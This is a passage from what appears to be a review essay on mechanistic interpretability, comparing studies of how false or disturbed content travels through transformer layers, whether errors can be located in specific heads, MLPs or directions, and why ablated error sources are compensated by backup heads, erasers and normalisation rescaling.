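The injection's effects spread even as the injected direction faded. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2 and recorded where heads at the final token attended. At layer 3, attention from all 32 heads increased most at the injected sentence in every trial. They then multiplied the residual stream at the final token by the matrix that produces the logits, to see which sentence number the model favoured at each layer. The favoured number was correct in 28% of trials at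 layer 4, 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20, compared with 20% for guessing.

By layer 20, the stream at a different token held information about the disturbance's location, in a different form. A researcher who tracked only the injected direction would conclude that the error was disappearing, while its influence on the answer was growing. This is clear evidence against the claim that an error keeps its content as it spreads. It supports the weaker claim that causal influence continues from layer to layer. It also fits the read-write account, because heads read the vector before it faded and wrote something else.

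Hahami and colleagues disturbed one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. The model was right up to 88% of the time when they injected the disturbance at layer 2, but did no better than chance when they injected it at layers 11 to 20. They conclude that late injections leave too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer.

Jaca and colleagues measured the length of the difference vector, regardless of its direction. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, tiny random changes to one token grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. Attention and MLP blocks can both amplify small disturbances. Normalisation counters this by dividing each block's input by the length of the stream and by removing the part of a disturbance that only lengthens the stream.

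These findings are compatible with those of Hahami and colleagues, because a network can amplify a disturbance while shrinking the part along its original direction. For example, if a disturbance starts as (1, 0, 0) and later becomes (0.3, 2, 1), its length grows from 1 to about 2.3, while the part along the original direction falls from 1 to 0.3. The two studies also differ in model and type of disturbance, so this reconciliation is possible but not demonstrated.

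In their bit-flip experiments, Huang and colleagues recorded whether the model still answered correctly, but did not measure length or direction. Without faults, Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.2% on a set of science questions. It scored 81.3% to 82.2% with a fault in any of its first 29 blocks, and 80.2% to 80.4% with a fault in one of the last three.

Huang and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that early and middle layers correct errors. But the gap is only one or two percentage points, whereas even early faults lower accuracy by at least three. Later layers may have absorbed part of the damage, but most of it did not depend on how many layers remained. Accuracy also does not show whether later layers removed a fault or it stayed in a direction that no important component reads.

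| Study | Disturbance | What it measured | Result across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahami and colleagues | Concept vector added to one sentence | Part remaining along the injected direction | Decays, while a readable answer builds up elsewhere |
| Jaca and colleagues | Tiny random change to one token | Total length of the difference | Grows, levels off, then shrinks |
| Huang and colleagues | One flipped bit | Accuracy of the final answer | Falls slightly more when the fault strikes the last three or four blocks |

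The opposition between neighbouring layers can't be the general explanation for these results. It was absent from the Phi models that Patrawala and colleagues tested, yet Huang and colleagues found a similar tolerance of early faults in Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek and Gemma, and Jaca and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in Phi-4-mini.

A disturbance can also persist by staying within the attention window of later tokens. Jaca and colleagues limited attention to a window of recent tokens and counted how many tokens two runs generated before they differed. With a very small window, the runs diverged almost at once. With a medium window, they often never diverged, because both runs produced the same first tokens and the disturbed prompt then fell outside the window. With a large window, the prompt stayed inside and the runs eventually diverged. So a disturbance that has no visible effect at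 first can still change the text much later, while it remains within the attention window.

### Proportional responses and plateaus

Jaca and colleagues found that the size of the difference in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to the size of the initial change. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* seems at first to contradict this, because it found almost no response to small disturbances and a strong response beyond a threshold.

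One likely reason for the difference is scale. In their main experiments, Jaca and colleagues changed the embeddings by less than a thousandth of a unit, close to the limit of the model's numerical precision, whereas rotating a vector by 10 degrees moves it by about 17% of its length. A response can be proportional for microscopic changes and still look flat beside the much larger response past the threshold. Suppose a disturbance of size *x* produces a response of 0.1*x* until *x* reaches 5, and then the response rises by 10 for each further unit. The response is exactly proportional between 0.001 and 0.01, but on a graph that runs up to *x* = 15, where the response reaches about 100, everything below 5 looks like a plateau.

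The layer where the response is measured may matter too. Jaca and colleagues found proportionality in the middle layers, whereas the plateau experiments mainly used the second-to-last layer, and plateaus become more pronounced the further the measurement is from the disturbance. The experiments also used different models and directions. To settle the question, a researcher would have to increase one disturbance from very small to large in a single model and measure the response at the same layers throughout.

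A falsehood such as "Europe" in place of "Brazil" is probably an error on the larger scale. The proportional effects of very small errors therefore give little reason to expect a half-strength falsehood to do half the harm.

### Concepts that arise from noise

All of these experiments start with a disturbance and measure what happens to it. The network can also produce content that corresponds to nothing in the input. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) fed 1.3 million images of pure noise to CLIP, a vision transformer trained on pictures and captions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting activations at each layer.

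Suresh and colleagues then showed the model 50,000 real photographs and checked which ones most strongly activated each of a sample of directions the autoencoders had learned. For many directions, the top 16 photographs shared a clear theme, even though the autoencoders had learned from noise alone. Adding some of these directions to the residual stream also made the model classify unrelated photographs as examples of the theme. They counted a direction as steerable only if it changed the label of all 32 photographs in a test batch. Steerable directions were most common in the early and middle layers.

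The noise contained no picture, so no earlier layer could have passed one on. The network's weights turned random variation into variation along meaningful directions. The propagation account can describe what happens next, but tracing the content backward leads only to noise. The read-write account describes how the error starts more naturally, because it says that components write a meaningful direction in response to an input that doesn't warrant it.

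This is weaker than showing that the model detects a dog in a particular noise image. A direction learned from noise can be meaningful in photographs but too weak to affect how the model classifies the noise.

Suresh and colleagues also scrambled real images and texts, and found that the number of active concepts rose as the input became less orderly, most of all in the middle layers. They interpret this as the model imposing familiar meanings on confusing input. But they counted concepts using autoencoders trained on ordinary images and text, which may need more directions to rebuild an unfamiliar activation. Part of the increase could therefore come from the autoencoders rather than the model.

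Suresh and colleagues tested the link to false statements separately, on the language model Gemma 2B. They report that the concepts active while the model reads a text predict how unfaithful its summary will be. This doesn't show that the concepts cause the mistakes, because a difficult text could both activate unusual concepts and be hard to summarise. To show that they do, a researcher would have to remove the suspect concepts while the model reads and check whether the summary becomes more accurate.

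## Can an error be located in a layer, a component or a subspace?

Researchers have to locate the concepts behind a mistake before they can remove them, and the two accounts define location differently. On the propagation account, an error's location is a layer and token position on its route where restoring the correct state restores the answer. For the prompt about the Amazon, this might be "layer 12, at 'Europe'". On the read-write account, a location consists of the component that writes the false vector, the direction it writes in, and the component that reads it. For the same prompt, this might be "an MLP in layer 5 writes along this direction, and a head in layer 20 copies the result to the comma".

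Most experiments test sites, because they replace the whole residual stream, or a component's whole output, at one place. Finding a direction requires a narrower patch that changes the state only along that direction.

### The two sites of factual recall

Meng and colleagues ran their tracing experiment on 1,000 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL predicts correctly. Restoring the clean state helped most at two sites. The early site is the last token of the subject's name, such as "Needle" in "Space Needle", around layer 15. The late site is the last token of the prompt, in the last layers, which was expected because the model computes its prediction from that position.

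They then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the name, restoring the best window of MLP outputs raised the probability of the right answer by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring the best window of attention outputs, centred on layer 32, raised the probability from 8.5% to 16.5%.

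The early MLP site is therefore a range of layers, and no single MLP in it is enough to restore the fact. Meng and colleagues propose that each of these MLPs adds properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the total to the end of the prompt. This explanation involves writes and reads, but their experiment did not test any direction in activation space.

To test whether the early site depends on later MLPs, another experiment restored the clean state at one layer but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention in the same way did not cause this loss. So a clean state in a low layer helps only because the MLPs above it turn the name into something else. This is evidence against the claim that the same content passes from layer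 to layer, but it fits the claim that each step causes the next.

The averages also hide differences between facts. To recall who makes Windows Media Player, the model depended on the token "Windows" rather than the end of the name. To recall Mitsubishi Electric's location, it depended on "Mitsubishi".

These results all concern correct information. The noise hides which landmark the prompt is about, and the restored state brings that information back. The corrupted run contains no false claim about the Space Needle to trace, and such a claim might not follow the path along which correct information can be restored.

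*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* recently traced facts in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and found the same two-site pattern. These models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. In a left-to-right model, the last token of a name is the first position that can receive information about the whole name, which might explain why recall happens there. In LLaDA and Dream, every position can attend to every other, but the early MLP site was still at the last token of the name, and attention dominated the late site.

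The peaks were weaker and more spread out than in comparable left-to-right models, even for facts that both models predicted with similar confidence. The researchers again had to restore windows of layers, because single layers had little effect. Dream began as a copy of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, so the results from LLaDA are more independent evidence.

### Wrong facts from correct prompts

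In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to locate actual mistakes within language models. They gave fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as "The capital city of France is", to versions of Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J with six to seven billion parameters, and collected the wrong answers.

They assumed that recall has two steps. MLPs in lower layers retrieve what the model has learned about the subject, and attention in upper layers then selects the attribute that the question asks for. To decide which step had failed, they used the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the model's final matrix to score each token in the vocabulary. They applied it to each MLP's output at the last token of the subject. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer, they classed the mistake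 as a selection failure, and otherwise as a retrieval failure.

| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Mistakes classed as failed retrieval | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Mistakes classed as failed selection | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The test for successful retrieval is lenient. If an answer's rank were random and independent at each of GPT-J's 28 layers, it would reach the top 1% at least once in about 24% of cases (1 − 0.99²⁸). Ranks in neighbouring layers are probably related, which would lower that figure, but some of GPT-J's 32.7% may still be due to chance. The test can also miss knowledge that is present, because an MLP may write the right attribute in a direction that upper heads read but the final matrix does not.

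Yu and colleagues therefore added a causal test that reverses the usual tracing experiment. They started with a run that gave a wrong answer and added noise to the subject's embedding, keeping only noise that shifted the model toward the right answer. They then exchanged single outputs between the two runs. For failed retrieval, the outputs with the largest effects came mostly from MLPs in lower layers. Yu and colleagues trace failed selection to attention in upper layers.

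This test has weaknesses too. Noise can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and noise that makes the right answer more likely may only have weakened the association with the wrong one. Yu and colleagues say they kept only noise that made the model prefer the right answer. But their stated cutoff, a log ratio below 1, would also allow noise that left the wrong answer up to 2.7 times as likely as the right one.

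If their division is roughly right, "location" means something different for each kind of mistake. In failed retrieval, a correct vector is missing, so there may be no false one to find. In failed selection, the lower layers wrote the right attribute, but upper-layer heads picked another, often one the model associates more strongly with the subject. This fits easily into the read-write account as a correct write followed by a faulty read. A supporter of the propagation account would have to say that the error entered at the upper heads, so there would be nothing to correct in earlier layers.

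### False labels in the prompt

In their swapped-label experiments, Halawi and colleagues put false labels in the prompt. The worked examples in their toy task label vegetables as "sport", and the model then has to classify "beet". They applied the logit lens to the residual stream at the last position, layer by layer, to find when the false labels begin to affect the answer.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples had correct or swapped labels. The two accuracies began to differ sharply at the "critical layer", after which accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with swapped ones. The split came between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J for all but two datasets, and at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B.

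To find out which components were responsible, they set the outputs of all late attention heads, all late MLPs, or both to zero. With swapped labels, average accuracy across 14 datasets changed as follows, with a standard error of about 1.5 points on each figure:

| Model | Full model | Without late heads | Without late MLPs | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
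| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, removing the late heads helped as much as removing the late layers entirely. It helped less in GPT-2 XL and had no clear effect in GPT-NeoX. The evidence that late heads cause the error therefore comes mainly from GPT-J.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that copy false labels, which they call false induction heads. They scored each head by how much it attends to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text:

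$$\text{PM} = \text{attention to same-class labels} - \frac{\text{attention to other labels}}{\text{number of labels} - 1}$$

With three possible labels, a head that gives 0.6 of its attention to same-class labels and a total of 0.2 to labels from the other two classes scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that divides its attention equally among the three classes scores 0. Scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layer.

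They chose the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J using only the toy task, so the results on the 14 real datasets are a fair test. Removing these heads narrowed the accuracy gap, whereas removing five random heads barely helped. As the explanation requires, the chosen heads also raised the logit of the swapped label on the toy task by 6.5 more than that of the correct one. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

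However, more than 60% of the gap remained. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they missed some components, or that setting outputs to zero put later layers in unusual states. When only half of the examples had swapped labels, removing the five heads closed 15% of the gap on average but widened it on some datasets.

On the propagation account, the false labels enter at the first layer and late attention heads carry them to the answer position, so the error passes through these heads but doesn't start there. Some heads had to matter, because attention is the only way for content to move between positions, but it was harder to predict that they would be so few and so late. In GPT-J, the false labels made little difference to the decoded answer for 13 layers, whereas an error that spread steadily from layer to layer would be expected to do damage early. However, the logit lens shows only what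 the final matrix can decode, so the labels may have influenced the answer position earlier in a form the lens doesn't show.

In the terms of the read-write account, Halawi and colleagues found the heads that do the reading and the vector those heads write, which favours the swapped label over the correct one. They did not find the direction that the heads read. To attend to labels from the same class, a head's queries and keys must respond to something about class. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model encodes whether each example is correct only after the critical layer, which would explain why the heads are in late layers. A researcher could test a candidate direction by changing the state at the example labels along it and checking whether the heads stop attending to those labels.

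### A false rule that several heads write in pieces

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* examined a similar error in more detail. The prompt contains sums that are all too large by one, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". Models that pick up the pattern answer 7. The researchers used path patching, which changes only what one component sends to another, and traced the extra 1 in Gemma-2 9B through three groups of heads:

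1. At the answer in each example, some heads attend to the "=" just before it. They appear to register that the answer differs from the expected one.
2. At the final "=", six heads attend back to those answers and write the instruction to add 1.
3. Heads in the last two layers appear to combine this with other information.

The researchers tested the six heads by replacing their outputs with those from a prompt with ordinary sums, which is a cleaner test than setting the outputs to zero. Accuracy on the off-by-one task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

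None of the six heads writes the whole "add 1" rule. The researchers added the heads' outputs one at a time to a prompt that only repeats numbers, such as "2=2" followed by "3=". One head raised the score of the next number up, and another raised the scores of all larger digits. Weaker heads outside the six lowered the score of the number itself or of the one below it. The outputs of nine heads together produced the full rule, even though it is not stored in any one place.

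The same mechanism also supports base-8 addition, so the researchers located a function that causes errors only with certain prompts. This may also be true of false induction heads, since copying labels is useful when the labels are correct.

### A search that found no single layer

In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) looked for a layer that determines how a model processes a wrong answer. He wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, and ran each one twice, once with a correct answer appended and once with an incorrect one. One question asks whether a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, should take aspirin or acetaminophen for a headache.

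Compared with the question alone, correct and incorrect answers shifted the residual stream by nearly the same distance, with an average difference of at most 5.5% at the reported depths. But the directions of the two shifts diverged, and the cosine between them fell to between 0.65 and 0.80 in the middle layers.

He then copied the state at one layer from the correct run into the incorrect run and measured recovery on the usual scale from 0 to 1. In Llama-2 13B, average recovery was close to 0 at every depth. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.32 on questions where a superficial cue favours the wrong answer, but the standard deviation was 0.96 and no group of layers showed consistent recovery.

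A third model, StableLM-2, seemed to recover fully at every layer, with an average recovery of 1.38 on one class of questions. Marín attributes this to an indexing error. His code stored this model's layers differently, so every patch inserted a state from near the end of the network instead of one from the matching layer. He excluded the model, so the result that no layer stands out comes from only two models.

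The two remaining models present a further difficulty. According to the paper, each pair of runs differs in only one appended token. If so, replacing the state at that token before any given layer would make the rest of the run identical to the correct run, and recovery would have to be 1 at every layer, including the first. Marín, however, treats recovery at the first layer as impossible.

Two details suggest that the appended answers were longer. His sample answers are whole sentences, and the two shifts point in the same direction at the embedding layer, which would be very unlikely if the position held two different words. If the answers were longer, the earlier words of the wrong answer were probably still in place when he patched the last position, and later attention could read them again. Low recovery would then be unsurprising and would not show that the error has no location.

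Marín cautiously concludes that his results fit both a process that involves many layers and a local mechanism that single-layer patching failed to detect. To distinguish between them, he calls for patching across several consecutive layers and intervening on specific directions in the residual stream. He also wants a control with an unrelated word, because the model may simply be conforming to whatever text it has been given. It is hard to describe the late layers of the larger models as rejecting the incorrect answer, since they favoured it over the correct one by about 11.5 to 1.

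### Patches that need a partner

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, carried out interventions on specific directions, though for a correct computation. They studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". To change the state *x* along chosen directions only, they used

$$x' = x + PP^{\top}(x_{\text{clean}} - x)$$

where the columns of *P* are perpendicular directions of length 1. If *P* contains every direction, this replaces the whole state. If *P* is the single direction (1, 0, 0), the state is (1, 4, 2) and the clean state is (3, 0, 5), the result is (3, 4, 2).

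They found a writer, a direction and a reader at each step:

1. At layer 13, the size of the first number lies along one direction at that number's position.
2. A head in layer 14 copies this information to the position of the second number, along a new direction that is almost perpendicular to the one for the second number.
3. Neurons in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 read both directions and compare the numbers. Freezing 12 of these neurons greatly weakened the effect of a patch.
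4. The result, which records whether the first or second number is larger, lies along a single direction after layer 15.

In one test, researchers gave the model a prompt asking for the maximum of 12 and 61. At the position of 12, they set the activation along the layer-13 direction to its value from a prompt with 99 and 61. The model then answered 12 rather than 99, because the later layers used the patched value only to decide which position held the larger number. Such patches succeeded in 94% of held-out cases with two-digit numbers, although they changed only one of 3,584 dimensions.

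This false answer is located more exactly than any error described so far, but it is artificial, and Hindupur and colleagues trained the direction to change the answer. A direction trained on only 16 examples worked on all of them but in just 69% of new cases, so they used 128 examples. This gap shows the risk, noted earlier, of fitting a direction to known results.

To find the head that copies the first number, the researchers patched one head at a time. A single head's output had almost no effect while the rest of the stream was still corrupted, so they also restored part of the stream at the same position and measured what the head added beyond that. This comparison makes sense because, if later neurons need both numbers, restoring one while the other is still wrong may change nothing, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit that needs both of its components. The problem does not arise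 everywhere, since patching along the copied direction alone did change answers in the two-number task.

A failed patch of one component is therefore weak evidence that the component has no role. Meng and colleagues found that patching single MLP outputs had almost no effect, but each output may still contribute to the answer without being able to restore it alone.

### Directions that a probe can read

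A researcher may also find a direction that contains information about an error and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) tests this in very small models, with two layers and one attention head per layer, trained on sequences of nested brackets such as "([{}])". To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

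Probes could partly recover how deeply nested each position was and how far apart two brackets were in the nested structure. Yet removing the two dimensions that best encoded that distance did not reduce accuracy, while removing two random dimensions reduced it by 20 percentage points on average. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random connection.

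The directions apparently matter as well as the attention connection, because the head uses them to find the matching bracket. When Sharma and colleagues also removed them from the head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends, attention to the matching bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89, from nearly 1.

The timing of the removal may explain the difference. The probes were trained on the output of the last block. If the directions were also removed there, the last attention head had already read them. An ablation can test whether a component uses a direction only if the direction is removed before that component reads it. A read-write location therefore has to include the component that reads the direction, because the same direction can matter to one component but not to later ones.

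The layer can also vary between models that do the same job. One of the bracket models, trained from a different random start, looked up the matching bracket in its first layer instead of its second, with similar accuracy. So an error found at one layer in one model may be at a different layer in another, even if both had the same design and training data.

### Which account the results favour

The table compares these results with the localisation predictions set out earlier.

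| Result | Strict propagation account | Read-write account |
|---|---|---|
| **Meng and colleagues:** windows of MLPs restore facts | Mixed. One whole state recovers about half of the loss, but no single MLP output recovers much. | Fits, though they tested no direction. |
| **Yu and colleagues:** right attribute retrieved, wrong one selected | Fits only if the error enters at the upper heads. | Favoured, if their classification is sound. |
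| **Halawi and colleagues:** late heads copy false labels | Fits as a late site on the route, but not as steady growth from the first layer. | Somewhat favoured. The direction that the heads read is unknown. |
| ***Function Induction and Task Generalization*:** several heads write parts of one rule | Counts against a single source and route. | Favoured. |
| **Marín:** no layer restores the answer | Inconclusive. | Inconclusive. |
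| **Hindupur and colleagues:** one direction reverses a comparison | Fits the causal steps, but not the claim that content stays the same. | Strongly favoured, for an artificial error. |
| **Sharma and colleagues:** one connection matters more than readable directions | Fits, since one connection carries the needed information. | Fits if the test targets the reader. Removing the directions from the stream did less than removing random ones. |

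A looser propagation account, in which errors take many routes and their content changes on the way, fits every result in the table. The evidence against the strict version is fairly good, but most of it comes from correct recall or artificial tasks. In the studies that began with false content in a prompt, researchers identified heads and what those heads write. They did not identify the direction that carries the false content into a head and show that changing it has a larger effect than an equally large change in a random direction.

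## Why can an error survive the removal of one of its sources?

When Halawi and colleagues removed five heads that copied false labels in GPT-J, more than 60% of the accuracy gap remained. They may have missed other heads that copy labels. Another possible reason is that later parts of the network change their outputs after a removal, which can leave the answer almost unchanged.

Two measurements help to separate the possibilities. A component's direct effect is what its own write adds to an answer's logit while every other component's output stays fixed. Its total effect includes the responses of later components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two after an ablation:

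$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Despite the name, some of the mechanisms behind this difference don't involve detecting a loss and making up for it.

### Four mechanisms that look alike

Suppose two components each write 1.0 along a direction that a later component reads. Removing one lowers the reading from 2.0 to 1.0. If the reader responds in proportion, its response halves and a researcher will notice. If its response levels off at a reading of 1.0, removing either writer leaves the response unchanged. The two components are duplicate writers, and neither changes its output when the other is removed.

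A backup component, by contrast, writes little while the main writer is active and starts writing in the same direction once the main writer is removed.

Loss of erasure can offset part of an ablation's effect without a second writer. For example, if a component writes 1.0 along the direction and a later component removes 0.8, 0.2 remains. When a researcher ablates the writer, the later component has nothing to remove and writes nothing. The ablation removes a direct effect of 1.0, but the total falls by only 0.2. If other components add 1.5 in favour of the same false answer, support for that answer falls from 1.7 to 1.5 and the error survives.

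The final normalisation can also hide a loss, because it divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Take a stream of length 10 that includes a write of length 6, perpendicular to everything else. Without that write, the stream has length 8, since 6² + 8² = 10². Normalisation now divides by a smaller number, so everything that remains becomes 10/8 = 1.25 times as large. Rushing and Nanda give the resulting change in a logit as

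$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where *S* and *S*′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation. If the logit was 4 and the removed write supplied 1 of it, the change is 0.25 × 4 − 1.25 × 1 = −0.25. Three quarters of the loss has disappeared, although no other component has changed its output.

| Mechanism | In the intact run | After the ablation | How to test for it |
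|---|---|---|---|
| **Duplicate writers** | Both write the same direction | The other writer's output stays the same | Remove both together |
| **Backup** | The backup writes little | The backup writes more | Hold the backup at its intact output |
| **Loss of erasure** | The eraser writes the negative | The eraser writes less of the negative | Check the sign of its contribution before the ablation |
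| **Rescaling** | The removed write lengthens the stream | The rest of the stream grows in proportion | Hold the normalisation factor fixed |

Fixing a later component's output at its pre-ablation value stops the compensation whether that component is a backup or an eraser. To tell which it is, a researcher also has to know what the component contributed before the ablation.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

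*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found this kind of compensation in GPT-2 small, on the John and Mary task described earlier. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name, called name movers, lowered the model's preference for that name by only 5%. The ablation triggered backup, as other heads, called backup name movers, began to contribute more. It also triggered loss of erasure, as two "negative" heads that normally lower the right name's score lowered it less, and one of them began to raise it.

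In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a somewhat larger fall on the same task. The logit difference between the names dropped from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups along with the main heads did 1.9 times the damage expected from their separate effects. When the researchers removed only the main heads but held the backups at their intact outputs, the difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups account for part of the compensation.

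In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether other layers compensate when one layer's output is replaced. They gave Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked first. When they replaced the attention output of layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed more to that token's logit. They called this compensation the Hydra effect.

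Late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response in later layers was most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the removed direct effect explained 92% of its variance. But almost all of the response there came from these MLPs, so the description of a new head taking over fits layer 18 better than layer 23.

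Some researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it.

Both studies used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda instead used ordinary text, removing individual heads from models in several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

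In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer often replaced a large share of the direct effect lost when an attention head was removed. For one head, the most responsive neuron replaced at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Such neurons were frequently erasers, but they differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined. An eraser found on one prompt therefore may not matter on the next.

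Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that rescaling replaces about 30% of a head's direct effect. Later work found that it played a smaller role on other tasks. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses examined. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, GPT-2's backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance. Rescaling is also unlikely to explain the gap that remained in GPT-J, because multiplying every logit by the same factor does not change which label scores highest.

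### A new response or an old one

Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent self-repair is usually opposition that was already there. They asked models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families whether short statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict.

An ordinary ablation measures a later component at only one strength of the missing signal. It can't distinguish a component that switches on after a loss from one that always responds in proportion. So Ahmad and colleagues varied the main neurons' signal in steps and measured how much each of 81 later directions supported the right verdict. In their notation, λ is 1 when the signal has its normal value, 0 when it is neutral and −1 when it has the value from the opposite statement. A component that switches on would give a flat line followed by a rise. Most of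 the directions instead followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is the direction's contribution when the signal is neutral. The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. For 52 of them it was negative, which means that they contributed more as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted measurements at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

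The eraser in the earlier example would have an "own" value of 0 and a slope of −0.8. It contributes −0.8 when the signal is at normal strength, 0 when it is neutral and +0.8 when it is reversed. A researcher who patches in a state from the opposite prompt could therefore mistake the eraser for a backup that supports the original answer, although it still responds to the signal in the same way. One neuron's contribution in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9 as Ahmad and colleagues weakened and reversed the signal.

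However, a head can have a negative slope and still support the answer in the intact run. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-2's backup heads contribute 0.57 at normal strength and 1.68 at neutral, which gives a slope of −1.11 although the heads support the answer throughout. They measured direct effects, while Ahmad and colleagues measured total effects. Ahmad and colleagues found negative slopes in all seven GPT-2 heads that followed their law, and conclude that the reported backup was the release of an existing coupling. The slopes fit that conclusion, but they fit heads that gradually take over equally well. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the main heads, so both studies count against a simple on-off switch.

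Some evidence suggests that backup and loss of erasure are separate mechanisms. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier text, removing them one at a time. With each removal, the backup heads contributed more, while the opposition normally provided by "copy suppression" heads fell almost to zero. The researchers then left the retrieval heads running and cut only their direct input to selected later heads. The suppression heads' opposition still weakened, but the backup heads hardly responded. So the suppression heads seem to react to what the retrieval heads write, and the backup heads seem to react to some change that reaches them through other components.

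### Causes that a single removal misses

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Aaron Mueller uses an example from philosophy to explain why testing one component at a time can miss a cause. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it corresponds to duplicate writers whose reader's response levels off.

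If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. This is preemption, and Billy's throw corresponds to a backup head. Backup heads usually make up for only part of the main head's lost effect, so researchers can still detect the main head by removing it. They may detect the backup only after removing the main head.

Preemption is well documented in language models, but in 2024 Mueller knew of no established case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. When several components push toward the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

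Heimersheim and Nanda's two toy circuits, described earlier, correspond to the logical operations AND (the right answer needs both components) and OR (either is enough). Corruption exposes the components of an AND circuit, and restoration exposes those of an OR circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest treating backup heads as imperfect OR circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third type, in which the components' contributions add up. It points out that most automated searches rely on corruption and so can't fully recover OR circuits. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends combining corruption and restoration.

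When a researcher studies errors, the two operations switch roles. Suppose that two sites each hold the false claim that the Amazon is in Europe, and that either is enough to make the answer wrong (an OR). The right answer then requires both sites to be correct (an AND). Restoring one site in the false run doesn't correct the answer, because the other site is still false, but inserting the false state at either site in a correct run makes the answer wrong. A researcher who only tries to repair the false run, one site at a time, would conclude that neither site matters.

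In Akarlar's results, wrong states broke correct runs much more often than correct states repaired wrong ones. Errors with several sources, each sufficient on its own, would produce this gap, but the control needed to rule out other causes is missing.

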